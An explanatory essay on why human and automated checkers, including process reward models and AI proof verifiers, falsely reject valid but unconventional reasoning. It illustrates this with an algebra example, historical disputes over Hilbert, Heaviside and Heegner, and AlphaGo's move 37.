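# Why checkers reject valid but unconventional reasoning steps

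## Steps, checkers and the two ways a check can fail

A false rejection happens when a checker marks a correct part of a piece of reasoning as wrong. Journal referees do this to proofs, teachers to homework, and computer programs to the output of other programs. Often the cause is mundane, such as a misread symbol, but sometimes the checker rejects the reasoning because it uses a technique the checker has rarely or never seen.

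The problem matters more in practice now because developers train language models, programs that produce text, on verdicts about reasoning. If a model writes out its solution to a mathematics problem line by line, and developers reward the lines a checker approves and penalize those it rejects, false rejections push the model away from methods that work. A correct method that is new to every checker seems especially likely to be rejected.

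### Steps, step labels and outcome rewards

A step is one checkable unit of a solution, such as a line of algebra or one inference in a proof. Where a step begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that evaluators usually split the text at sentence ends or blank lines, which can produce steps of very uneven size. A long step can leave several inferences implicit, so the checker has to reconstruct them. Splitting the text into short steps can separate a risky-looking move from the later line that makes it safe.

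A step is valid if it follows from the preceding steps, whether or not the checker can see that it does. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same standard, validity given the preceding steps, for its labels. A step is unconventional if its technique is rare in the checker's training or experience. This is separate from validity, since many invalid steps are conventional.

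A checker is any person or program that judges steps or whole solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts automatic checkers by how they work. Answer checkers compare the final answer with a key. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests, or pass a proof written in a formal language to proof-checking software. Model-based checkers are language models that read a response and judge it. Some checkers, human or automatic, also get a reference solution, which is a known correct solution for comparison.

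An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer, a passed test or a won game. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models rely on these rewards, largely because they need few resources and no human annotation. But they can reward a wrong argument that ends in a right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a set of olympiad-level problems on which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning.

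A step label is a verdict on a single step. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), step labels and an outcome reward both show that a correct solution has no mistakes. If the solution is incorrect, the outcome reward shows that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is.

Checking every step by hand is expensive, so researchers train a process reward model, which learns from step labels to score each step of a new solution. The labels come from people, as in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, or are computed from sampled attempts to finish the solution. Lightman and colleagues' model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single low step score can therefore make the whole score low. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, but if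 one of them falls to 0.10, the score drops to about 0.08.

The simplest use of such scores is to pick solutions. A language model writes many attempts at the same problem, and the process reward model selects the one with the highest score. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, Lightman and colleagues got a correct solution this way 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% with a reward model trained on outcomes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses. In search, the scores are used to choose which unfinished solutions to extend and which to drop. In training, they serve as rewards for the policy, the model that writes the solutions, and so change the probabilities it gives to possible next steps.

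### False rejection and false acceptance

A check of a single step can end in four ways.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is valid** | True acceptance | False rejection |
| **Step is invalid** | False acceptance | True rejection |

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also call a checker's false rejections over-critical mistakes and its false acceptances under-critical ones.

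Each row of the table yields an error rate. The false rejection rate is the number of false rejections divided by the number of valid steps. The false acceptance rate is the number of false acceptances divided by the number of invalid steps. Both rates can also be calculated for whole proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested an AI checker on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. The checker accepted 8 of the valid proofs and none of the invalid ones, so its false rejection rate was 3/11, or 27%, and its false acceptance rate was zero. On the 888 expert-graded proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs and falsely accepted 26.7% of the invalid ones, averaged over four runs.

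How far to trust a particular rejection depends on both rates and on what share of the steps were valid to begin with. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 steps, of which 900 are valid, and rejects 45 of the valid steps (5%) and 80 of the 100 invalid ones. Then 36% of its 125 rejections are false, even though its false rejection rate is only 5%.

Papers differ on which verdict they call "positive". Gupta and Joshi treat acceptance as positive, so a false rejection is a false negative. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of competition-level proofs with a label on every step, does the same. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses that test set but treats "contains error" as positive, so a false rejection is a false positive. Sun also lists rejected valid proofs as false positives. A low false positive rate can therefore mean either that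 a checker rarely rejects good work or that it rarely accepts bad work.

### A valid step that breaks a familiar rule

Take the equation 2x + 3 = 7. The usual method is to subtract 3 and divide by 2. Suppose a student multiplies both sides by x instead:

1. 2x + 3 = 7
2. 2x² + 3x = 7x, after multiplying both sides by x
3. 2x² − 4x = 0, after subtracting 7x from both sides
4. 2x(x − 2) = 0, so x = 0 or x = 2
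5. Substituting 0 into the original equation gives 3 = 7, which is false. Substituting 2 gives 7 = 7. The solution is x = 2.

Every line is valid. Line 2 follows from line 1 because multiplying two equal quantities by the same number, even zero, keeps them equal. Any x that satisfies line 1 must therefore also satisfy lines 2 and 3, so it must be 0 or 2. This shows that there are no *other* solutions. The student then determines in line 5 whether 0 and 2 are both solutions.

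Now give this work to a checker who applies the rule "never multiply by something that may be zero". The checker marks line 2 wrong. The rule has a sensible purpose: when x is 0, line 2 reads 0 = 0, which is true whatever line 1 says, so nobody can reason backwards from line 2 to line 1. A student who stopped at line 4 and reported both numbers would have the wrong answer. The rule prevents that mistake by requiring each line to be equivalent to the one before. The solution above doesn't need equivalence, though. It needs only that line 2 follows from line 1, plus a check at the end. Multiplying by x can add a candidate but can't lose one. (Dividing by x is the dangerous direction. Going from 2x² − 4x = 0 to 2x − 4 = 0 silently loses the solution x = 0 of the first equation.)

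An outcome reward would give this solution full credit, since the answer is 2. The step label for line 2 would count against it.

The same checker might well approve another argument of the same form. To solve √x = x − 2, textbooks square both sides, obtain x = 1 or x = 4, and discard 1 by substitution. Squaring, like multiplying by x, can add false candidates, and the final check removes them. The difference is that students learn to square and check, but hardly anyone learns to do the same with multiplication by x.

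### Four verdicts that look like rejection

A mark of "wrong" against line 2 could mean that the step is false, that it is not justified, that the checker cannot follow it, or that it is pointless, and a yes-or-no label does not distinguish between these.

A checker that calls a step false should be able to point to the error. Sun allows the AI checker to mark a step as flawed only if it can show a false statement, an invalid inference, a contradiction or a misapplied theorem. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) give their checker an example of such an error: the claim that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. The claim fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 − 3 = 2 is not greater than 4 − 1 = 3. No such counterexample exists for multiplying both sides of an equation by x.

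A step is unjustified when its conclusion may be true but the argument for it is missing or incomplete. In this case, Huang and Yang instruct their checker to record a "justification gap", assume the conclusion, and continue with the rest. They concede that a minor gap may just be concise writing. How much a writer may skip depends on the reader, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) treats some of these cases as subjective. Checkers can be far too demanding here. In their error analysis, Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to over-strictness, meaning that the model treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations and the like as real errors.

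The standard for filling a gap can also work against unconventional methods. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes instructions for a checker to report a critical error if the proof depends on a step and a competent reader couldn't supply the step's missing justification by "standard methods only". A correct new technique should pass if every detail is written out, because it then has no gap, but it would fail if it were described as briefly as mathematicians describe old ones.

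When a checker cannot follow a step, that shows a limit of the checker. Sun gives this outcome a separate status, "open", and states that failure to prove a difficult theorem does not by itself count as a flaw. One of the valid proofs in that test concerned a family of symmetry groups that specialists tacitly assume to consist of matrices. Without this convention, the AI checker relied on the general definition, which allows other cases, and could not complete the step. The separate status did not change the verdict, because the system rejects any proof after five consecutive attempts without progress.

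A pointless step is valid but does not help. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from utility, a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Of the four judgments, this is the only fair complaint about line 2, because the detour through a quadratic equation takes longer than subtracting 3. But utility is an unreliable standard for new methods. One way to measure it is to check whether the step follows a known correct solution. Most reasoning problems have many solution paths, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) observes, and a step on an undiscovered path matches no reference. Another way is to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Some process reward models learn from validity labels and others from utility labels, so a low score may mean that a step is wrong or only that it looks unpromising.

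### Random and systematic errors

Two checkers with the same false rejection rate can treat an unconventional method very differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, while systematic errors depend on what the response contains. In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct arithmetic answer that contained a particular formatting symbol.

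If r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate, a checker approves a valid step with probability 1 − r and an invalid one with probability a, so validity raises the chance of approval by 1 − r − a. If errors are purely random, this advantage is the same for every technique. For the checker in the earlier example, with r = 0.05 and a = 0.20, it is 0.75.

Suppose instead that the 45 valid steps the checker rejected were all the valid steps that used one rare technique. The overall rate is still 5%, but for that technique r equals 1 and the advantage becomes −a, which is at most zero. The checker is then no more likely to accept a correct use of the technique than an incorrect one. Finding this problem requires counting rejections separately for each technique, because the overall error rate doesn't show it.

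Repeating a check helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Kong and colleagues built a checker that accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs in a held-out test of 94 proofs. They then required eight separate passes to agree before accepting a proof. If each pass had erred independently at the same rate on every valid proof, only about 19% of the valid proofs would have passed all eight (0.814⁸). Instead, 79.4% did, so the passes must have rejected largely the same valid proofs. This rules out chance as the cause, but it does not establish that unfamiliar techniques were responsible. Another pass by the same checker would have accepted few of the rejected proofs.

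## Mathematical methods that referees and readers first refused

Old disputes in mathematics can help show whether an unfamiliar technique caused a rejection, because mathematicians have since settled whether the work was correct, and some of the checkers' reasons survive. In 1890 the algebraist Paul Gordan objected to a proof by David Hilbert that students now routinely learn. In 1894 the Royal Society of London refused a paper by Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught electrical theorist. After 1952, number theorists dismissed Kurt Heegner's solution of a problem that dated back to Carl Friedrich Gauss.

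### Hilbert's proof without a construction

Hilbert's theorem answered a question about invariants. An invariant is an expression in the coefficients of a polynomial that keeps its value when the variables change in certain ways. Take the quadratic ax² + 2bxy + cy² and replace x by x + ty. The coefficients become a, b + at and c + 2bt + at². The quantity b² − ac stays the same, because the new terms cancel:

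(b + at)² − a(c + 2bt + at²) = b² − ac

Every other invariant of this quadratic is a polynomial in b² − ac. Polynomials of higher degree have more invariants, and nineteenth-century algebraists wanted to know whether a finite list of them always generates the rest. Gordan proved in 1868 that it does for polynomials in two variables, using a procedure that produces the list. For twenty years nobody managed to extend his calculations to the general case.

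In 1888 Hilbert proved the finite basis theorem instead of trying to calculate the list. He showed that any collection of polynomials, however large, contains finitely many members F₁, …, Fₘ such that every other member has the form A₁F₁ + … + AₘFₘ, where the A's are also polynomials.

A simple case shows how such an argument works. Suppose the collection contains only single terms such as x³y² or xy⁷. Pick any member, say x³y². A member that is not a multiple of it must have an x-exponent of 0, 1 or 2, or a y-exponent of 0 or 1. This gives five families, each with one exponent fixed, so the member of a family with the lowest other exponent divides all the rest. Every member of the collection is therefore a multiple of one of at most six terms. The argument is complete, but it may not show how to find those terms. If membership in the collection depends on a hard question, a lowest exponent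 exists, but possibly nobody knows what it is.

Hilbert applied the basis theorem to all invariants of positive degree. Each one then equals A₁F₁ + … + AₘFₘ, where the F's are invariants but the A's need not be. A kind of averaging introduced by Arthur Cayley turns the A's into invariants too, without changing the sum. These new A's have lower degree than the original invariant, so the same argument applies to them. After finitely many rounds, every invariant is written in terms of the F's alone, so the F's are the finite list.

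Felix Klein, who edited the journal *Mathematische Annalen*, asked Gordan about Hilbert's full-length paper. Gordan replied in February 1890 that the theorems were important and correct, but that the proof of the basis theorem did not meet even modest standards for a mathematical proof. He complained that Hilbert thought it beneath him to set out his thoughts by formal rules and considered it enough that nobody could contradict him.

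Gordan objected that the proof lacked justification, and he probably had some trouble following it, but he did not call any step false. Hilbert answered that he would change nothing until someone raised a definite objection to his reasoning, and Klein printed the paper as it stood. Hilbert was in effect asking for Sun's rule that a checker must show the error. Gordan also had a point, since a proof may go uncontradicted because nobody has understood it.

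In the usual story, by contrast, Gordan exclaims, "This is not Mathematics, it is Theology!" A contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, in *mathematics versus theology* (1999), treated the remark as something mathematicians rightly remember Gordan for. Colin McLarty, a philosopher of mathematics, has traced its history, and Corfield (2007), in *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2*, described a talk in which McLarty challenged the story. The earliest known printed source is a 1914 obituary of Gordan, published about 25 years after he supposedly made the remark. Even if Gordan did say it, he may have been joking.

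The legend and the letter to Klein are evidence for different things. In the legend, an old expert rejects a whole type of proof because it constructs nothing, whereas in the letter Gordan accepts the result and wants a better-ordered argument. He worked on that argument himself, and in 1899 he published his own proof of Hilbert's theorem, which reduces the problem to single terms much as in the example above. Hilbert had already supplied the missing construction in an 1893 paper on how to find the generating invariants.

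### Heaviside's algebra of differentiation

Heaviside studied how currents change after a battery is connected to a circuit or telegraph cable. Such problems lead to differential equations, in which he replaced "differentiate with respect to time" with the letter p and then did algebra with p as if it were a number.

For example, let a coil with resistance R and inductance L receive a voltage of 1 from time t = 0, starting with no current. The current i satisfies L·di/dt + R·i = 1. Write a for R/L. Heaviside's method, as *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007) sets it out, runs like this:

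1. Replace d/dt by p, which gives (R + Lp)·i = 1.
2. Divide, which gives i = 1/(R + Lp).
3. Expand in powers of 1/p, which gives i = (1/R)(a/p − a²/p² + a³/p³ − …).
4. Read 1/p as "integrate from time 0". Integrating the constant 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2!, and so on. Hence i = (1/R)(at − a²t²/2! + a³t³/3! − …).
5. Recognise the series, which gives i = (1/R)(1 − e^(−at)).

The current starts at zero and climbs towards 1/R, and substituting it into the original equation confirms that this answer is right. But a careful reader could object to nearly every line of the derivation. For example, it divides by p, which is an instruction to differentiate, without explaining why that is allowed. Integrating the derivative of a function f gives f(t) − f(0), so 1/p undoes p only if f(0) = 0. The current in this circuit meets that condition, but step 2 does not state it.

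Step 3 is worse because ordinary algebra also permits expanding the same fraction in rising powers of p, as (1/R)(1 − p/a + p²/a² − …). Differentiating a constant voltage gives zero, so every term after the first disappears and the current is 1/R from the start. This is the correct long-run current, but it is wrong at every earlier moment. The algebra alone does not determine which expansion to use, so someone who knows only the stated rules can follow them and get a wrong answer.

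Heaviside departed further from accepted practice in his work on long cables. In a cable with resistance R and capacitance C per unit length and negligible inductance, the voltage v at distance x obeys d²v/dx² = RC·dv/dt, the equation for heat spreading along a rod. Heaviside wrote p for d/dt and treated RCp as a number, which gave v = e^(−x√(RCp)) as the solution that fades with distance. The current entering the cable is then √(C/R)·p^½ applied to the unit voltage. Ordinary calculus does not define half a differentiation, but Fourier's methods had already solved this problem without operators, giving a current of √(C/R)/√(πt). Heaviside matched the two expressions, concluded that p^½ applied to the unit voltage equals 1/√(πt), and used this value in other problems. The general rule is correct, though he inferred it from one case.

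The method also produced divergent series, whose terms eventually grow so that the sum has no limit. For one kind of transmission line, the current depends on a function of x, where x is proportional to time. Heaviside had two series for it. In the first,

1 − x + 3x²/(2!)² − 15x³/(3!)² + …

the sum converges, but slowly when x is large. In the second,

(1/√(2πx)) · [1 + 1/(8x) + 9/(2!(8x)²) + 225/(3!(8x)³) + …]

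the sum diverges for every x. At x = 2 the true value is 0.3085. The convergent series begins 1 − 2 + 3 − 3.33 + 2.92, which is not much help to someone calculating by hand. The first five terms of the divergent series give 0.3092, an error of about a quarter of one per cent. Adding more terms spoils the result, and after eleven terms the sum has reached 0.368. Heaviside's practice was to stop near the smallest term.

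Mathematicians had long known of such behaviour. Davison (2023), in *Divergent Series and Asymptotic Expansions, 1850-1900*, gives the example of the Stirling series for factorials. Thomas Bayes showed that it diverges in a letter published in 1763, but people kept using it because it works. Niels Henrik Abel called divergent series "the invention of the devil" in 1828. George Stokes used them mid-century without a thorough justification, relying on the agreement between his numbers and laboratory measurements. In 1886 Henri Poincaré and Thomas Stieltjes began the systematic theory. In Poincaré's definition, a divergent series represents a function if, for any fixed number of terms, as x grows, the error becomes negligible compared with the last term kept. A justification for series of Heaviside's kind was therefore becoming available eight years before the Royal Society refused his paper,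 though the subject was not fully rigorous until about 1920.

The Society received Heaviside's *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I* in December 1892 and printed it in its *Proceedings*. Part II followed in 1893. By custom, referees interfered little with papers there by Fellows of the Society, such as Heaviside. Part III, however, went to William Burnside, a mathematician later famous for his work on groups. According to the Society's catalogue, *Referee's report by William Burnside* (1894) runs to nine manuscript pages, advises against publication and criticises the mathematical method. Burnside also wanted a reference to "Quaternian professors" removed because it might cause offence.

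Heaviside learned that the paper was in the archives and that the Society wanted him to withdraw it. In the *Letter from Oliver Heaviside, on his paper 'On operations in physical mathematics'*, he took this to mean that the paper was not worth printing, an idea that "cannot be entertained for a moment by the author thereof!" If the decision stood, he preferred to publish elsewhere.

*Heaviside's Operator Calculus* attributes Burnside's refusal to Heaviside's free use of divergent series. This fits the sequence of events better than the story engineers long told, in which Burnside refused the operators themselves, since the Society had already printed two papers full of operators. *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), the text of a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, also disputes the engineers' story. It notes that mathematicians in Britain and France knew the symbolic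 calculus well before Heaviside's birth, and says the refusal "had nothing to do with his use of symbolic methods". Burnside was refusing a way of using familiar objects that his colleagues had spent decades learning to distrust, so it is too simple to say that the checker had never seen the technique.

Heaviside's own account supports the verdict "unjustified". In the second volume of *Electromagnetic Theory* (1899), he included much of the refused material and warned readers that there was "no pretence of logical rigour". He described physicists' methods as "logically unintelligible to a purist" until somebody develops them properly. His complaint was about how a referee should treat work in that state. He argued that an explorer in unknown country cannot follow the shortest logical route, and that the proper time for corrections is later. In a passage first published in November 1894,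 he wrote that rejections of this kind make a learned society appear to exist partly for the "active discouragement of work of a less conventional character".

Heaviside checked his results by long numerical calculations and by substituting solutions back into the original equations. These checks are good evidence for a particular current in a particular cable, but much weaker evidence for a general rule about the operator p. Such a rule may work in a hundred circuits that start without current and fail in one where current is already flowing. Some of his results were wrong because he had not asked when his rules apply.

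Thomas Bromwich justified the method in 1916 by rewriting the operators as integrals over complex numbers, and other mathematicians found further justifications. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930), a Bell Labs paper, singles out Bromwich's formula as "very important". Students now learn a version that uses the Laplace transform, which multiplies a function f(t) by e^(−st), where s is a number, and integrates from t = 0 to infinity. The transform of the derivative of f is s times the transform of f, minus f(0). For a circuit that starts with no current, f(0) is zero, so differentiation becomes multiplication by s, and Heaviside's algebra with p becomes ordinary algebra with s. When f(0) is not zero, his rule needs that term as a correction. The transform also gives Heaviside's result for the half-derivative, because the transform of 1/√(πt) is 1/√s.

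Whether Burnside's refusal was a false rejection depends on how one states the steps. The coil calculation is valid line by line if "starting from zero" is added. Heaviside's general rules were not valid as he wrote them, and a referee could have produced counterexamples.

### Heegner and the missing line

Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way. Adding the square root of a negative number can break this rule. With √−5 included, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and it is one when unique factorisation holds. Mathematicians knew nine values of d for which adding √−d gives a class number of one (1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163), and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more. The class number one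 problem was to prove that this tenth value does not exist.

Heegner, who held no university post, published his proof in the journal *Mathematische Zeitschrift* in 1952. He used modular functions, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. Their values at points built from √−d are often roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The main case is the one where d leaves remainder 3 on division by 8, since easier arguments deal with the rest. In a modern arrangement, Heegner's argument starts from a whole number γ, the cube root of a value of one modular function, and a number α, which comes from another. The two satisfy

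α¹² − γα⁴ − 16 = 0

which means that α⁴ is a root of the cubic z³ − γz − 16 = 0.

The next line, the disputed one, is that α *itself* is also a root of a cubic with whole-number coefficients, x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0. This is far from obvious, because the fourth root of a number is usually more complicated than the number. For instance, 2 is a whole number, but its fourth root satisfies no polynomial equation of degree below four with whole-number coefficients. Since α⁴ needs a cubic, one would expect α to need a polynomial of degree up to twelve.

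If the line is true, the rest is school algebra and one classical equation. From the cubic for α one can compute the cubic for α², and from that the cubic for α⁴, whose coefficients must agree with those of z³ − γz − 16. Comparing the constant terms gives c⁴ = 16, so c = 2 after a choice of sign for α. The cubic for α⁴ has no z² term, and this gives

2b² − 4a²b + a⁴ + 8a = 0

It follows that a and b are even. Writing a = −2X and b = 4X² + 2Y turns the condition into

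Y² = 2X(X³ + 1)

This equation has exactly six solutions in whole numbers. Each solution gives a value of s = X² + Y, which determines γ through the formula γ = −32s(2s³ + 1). The value of γ then determines d.

| X | Y | γ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −32 | 11 |
| −1 | 0 | −96 | 19 |
| 2 | −6 | −960 | 43 |
| 1 | 2 | −5,280 | 67 |
| 2 | 6 | −640,320 | 163 |

These are the six known values of d that leave remainder 3 when divided by 8. There is no seventh solution, so there is no tenth square root.

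Heegner took what he needed about α from Heinrich Weber's textbook on algebra. Number theorists believed that Weber had not proved all of it, and they set the paper aside. The journal had accepted the article, so the rejection came from readers, and it again amounted to "unjustified". Heegner's obscure style made it harder to check whether the doubt was warranted, so some readers may never have judged the line itself.

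Numerical checks would have encouraged a doubtful reader. For d = 163 the table gives the cubic x³ − 4x² + 28x + 2. The equation for α⁴ gives a value of about 0.000025, so |α| ≈ 0.0707, and −0.0707 satisfies the cubic to the accuracy of the calculation. The same test works for the other five values, but it can't settle the matter because the theorem is about a possible tenth square root that nobody has seen. If one existed, the line about α would have to hold for it too, and only a proof could show that, so the critics were right to demand a justification.

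Heegner died in 1965. In 1966 Alan Baker and Harold Stark proved the theorem, Baker by an entirely different method and Stark with modular functions. Stark then returned to Heegner's paper and, in a twelve-page article of 1969 on the supposed gap, supplied the argument for the doubtful step. Max Deuring had also repaired the proof by then. The comparison of coefficients and the equation in X and Y needed no correction. Caeiro and Darmon (2025), in *The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points*, credit Heegner, Baker and Stark together with the complete list.

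### Refusals that were not about a step

Sometimes checkers don't get as far as reading the mathematics. In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. The conjecture states that if a function z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never takes the same value twice inside the circle of radius 1, then the size of each aₙ is at most n. De Branges had previously announced important results that turned out to be wrong, and the new proof was part of a book-length typescript, which American specialists were slow to read.

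De Branges's argument reduced the conjecture to an inequality about a family of polynomials. Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, tested many cases by computer and then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such polynomials. Askey recognised the inequality as one that he and George Gasper had published in 1976. That spring de Branges travelled to Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists worked through the proof with him over several weeks, confirmed it and helped to shorten it. The proof appeared in print in 1985. Mathematicians had put off checking it because they distrusted de Branges, which wasn't unreasonable for readers with limited time.

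The paper that introduced interactive proofs was refused in a different way. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed that a proof could be a conversation in which the checker asks random questions. Suppose that one of two balls is red and the other green, and that a colour-blind checker doubts that they differ. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is guessing has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the checker that the balls differ, without revealing which one is red.

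Major conferences rejected versions of the paper three times before one accepted it in 1985. In 1993 it shared the first Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science. The conferences did not reject it for errors. Much of its contribution lay in new definitions, which may seem pointless but can't be false in the way an inference can. A committee with a fixed number of places has to judge whether a definition is worthwhile before anyone knows what it will lead to.

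### How the objections compare

None of the five refusals rested on a demonstration that an essential step was false. Gordan wanted more justification, as did Heegner's readers. Burnside criticised a method whose author admitted that it lacked rigour, and he had the best grounds of the three for calling some general statements false. De Branges's early readers mostly gave no verdict on the steps, and the conference committees judged a paper's worth. Five cases are too few to give a rate, and people retell them because the refused work turned out to be right. They do show that labelling a step "wrong" would have misstated most of these objections.

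Readers doubted one line of Heegner's proof, the claim about α, but the lines after it were sound. A yes-or-no step label would still have recorded that doubt. If the step scores were multiplied, a low score for that line would have lowered the score of the whole proof. An outcome reward would have approved the proof, but also any worthless argument that ended with the list of nine fields, which mathematicians already expected.

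Hilbert's demand for a definite objection would have protected his own paper and probably Heegner's. It would have separated Heaviside's sound calculation for the coil from his rules that needed conditions. But it would also let through any gap that the checker can't turn into a counterexample, and no one could produce a counterexample to a statement about an unknown tenth square root.

The delays varied with how soon a competent person had a reason to work through the argument. Klein printed Hilbert's paper in the year of Gordan's complaint, and the Leningrad seminar checked its proof in weeks. It was 22 years before Bromwich justified Heaviside's calculus, and about 16 before Heegner's proof was repaired. Mathematicians accepted both after someone else had rewritten the doubtful steps with tools they already trusted.

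## Game moves that experts misjudged

Experts can take years to settle a disputed proof, as they did with Heegner's, but a doubtful move in a board game is tested within hours because the game is played to a result. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have made many moves that experts first took for mistakes. AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, made the most famous one in Seoul in March 2016, during a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

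### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. They count lines from the nearest edge. A row of stones on the third line secures the two lines between it and the edge as territory, and a row on the fourth line secures three if it holds.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually extends along the edge and gains territory there, while the attacker gains strength towards the centre. Players often make this trade against a stone on the third line. In game 2, Lee put a stone on the fourth line at the right side, and AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit against it, on the fifth line. Players conventionally avoided this because it lets the opponent take three lines of territory instead of two, which they thought was too much to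 give up for strength in the centre.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commenting on the game in English, at first thought someone had relayed the move incorrectly. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, he suggested a "more normal move" that would have supported AlphaGo's stones lower down. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) quotes one commentator calling it "a very strange move" and another saying, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. He said he had never seen a human play the move, but called it beautiful. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, he says it "goes against all conventional teaching".

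The convention had exceptions. A contributor to the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* pointed out that the Japanese champion Takemiya Masaki had limited his opponents' positions from the sixth line, and would probably have approved of the move.

The shoulder hit was hard to judge partly because it depended on earlier moves. The reporter Cade Metz, quoted in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (2016), said it did not seem to connect with what had come before. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, saw a connection. AlphaGo had already broken convention at move 15 by making a small threat that players usually make much later. Move 29 added to that position, and the shoulder hit made "the whole thing work", leaving AlphaGo with ten points of territory there. A checker who labelled each move as it was played would probably have marked move 15 wrong long before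 its purpose was visible.

### What "one in ten thousand" measured

After the game, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, looked up the program's calculations and found that it had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play move 37. This was not the chance that the move was good, or that AlphaGo would choose it. Google described the figure correctly at the time, as the chance "of being played by a human". The looser wording in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", makes the choice look like a lucky accident.

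The one-in-ten-thousand estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet server, played by strong players but not specifically professionals. The network predicted the human's move correctly 57.0% of the time. That figure doesn't show how accurate its estimates are for moves to which it assigns very low probabilities, so "one in ten thousand" is best read as "almost never".

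The probability also depends on which games a network has learned from. The move is unconventional for a network that imitates humans. KataGo, a stronger open-source program, learned from its own games instead, and the move is quite ordinary for one of its recent networks, which gives it a probability of about 25% before doing any search.

### How search overruled the estimate

AlphaGo used the human probabilities to decide where to look, and let the results of looking decide what to play. Before each move it ran many simulations. A simulation starts from the current position, follows promising moves through a tree of possible continuations, evaluates the position it reaches, and adds the result to the record of every move along the way. At each point it follows the move with the highest score:

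score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. Everything after Q is a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high P or few visits.

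Silver and colleagues used c = 5 in the match against Fan. Suppose the search has made 10,000 visits, so √N is 100. An untried move with P = 0.0001 then gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05. A conventional move with P = 0.3 starts with a far larger bonus, but after about 3,000 visits its bonus is also 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 3,000 = 0.05. The bonuses then no longer reflect the human preference of three thousand to one, and the choice between the two moves depends on their evaluations.

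Suppose the search tries the rare move and rates it 0.1 higher than the conventional one, a difference of five percentage points in winning chance. Ignoring other candidates, the search returns to the conventional move only when that move's bonus has grown to 0.1, at about 40,000 total visits. By then the rare move has had some 30,000 visits and the conventional one 3,000. AlphaGo plays the rare move because it chooses the move with the most visits.

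The rule still works against unfamiliar moves. If the first evaluation of the rare move had been too low by chance, and had put it 0.1 below the conventional move, its bonus would have dropped to 0.025 and it would not have had another visit until the total passed at least 160,000. A good move can lose its chance this way if time runs out. (The example illustrates the rule and does not reconstruct the search behind move 37. AlphaGo rescales the network's probabilities before using them as P, and its settings in Seoul may have differed.)

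AlphaGo averaged two evaluations of each position. One came from a rollout, here a game played quickly to its end by a simple program that imitates humans. The other came from a value network, which predicts the winner from the position alone. Human habit could not explain the high evaluation of Move 37, and *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that it must have come from the value network. The paper also argues that another copy of AlphaGo, trained the same way, might never have learned to value the move highly.

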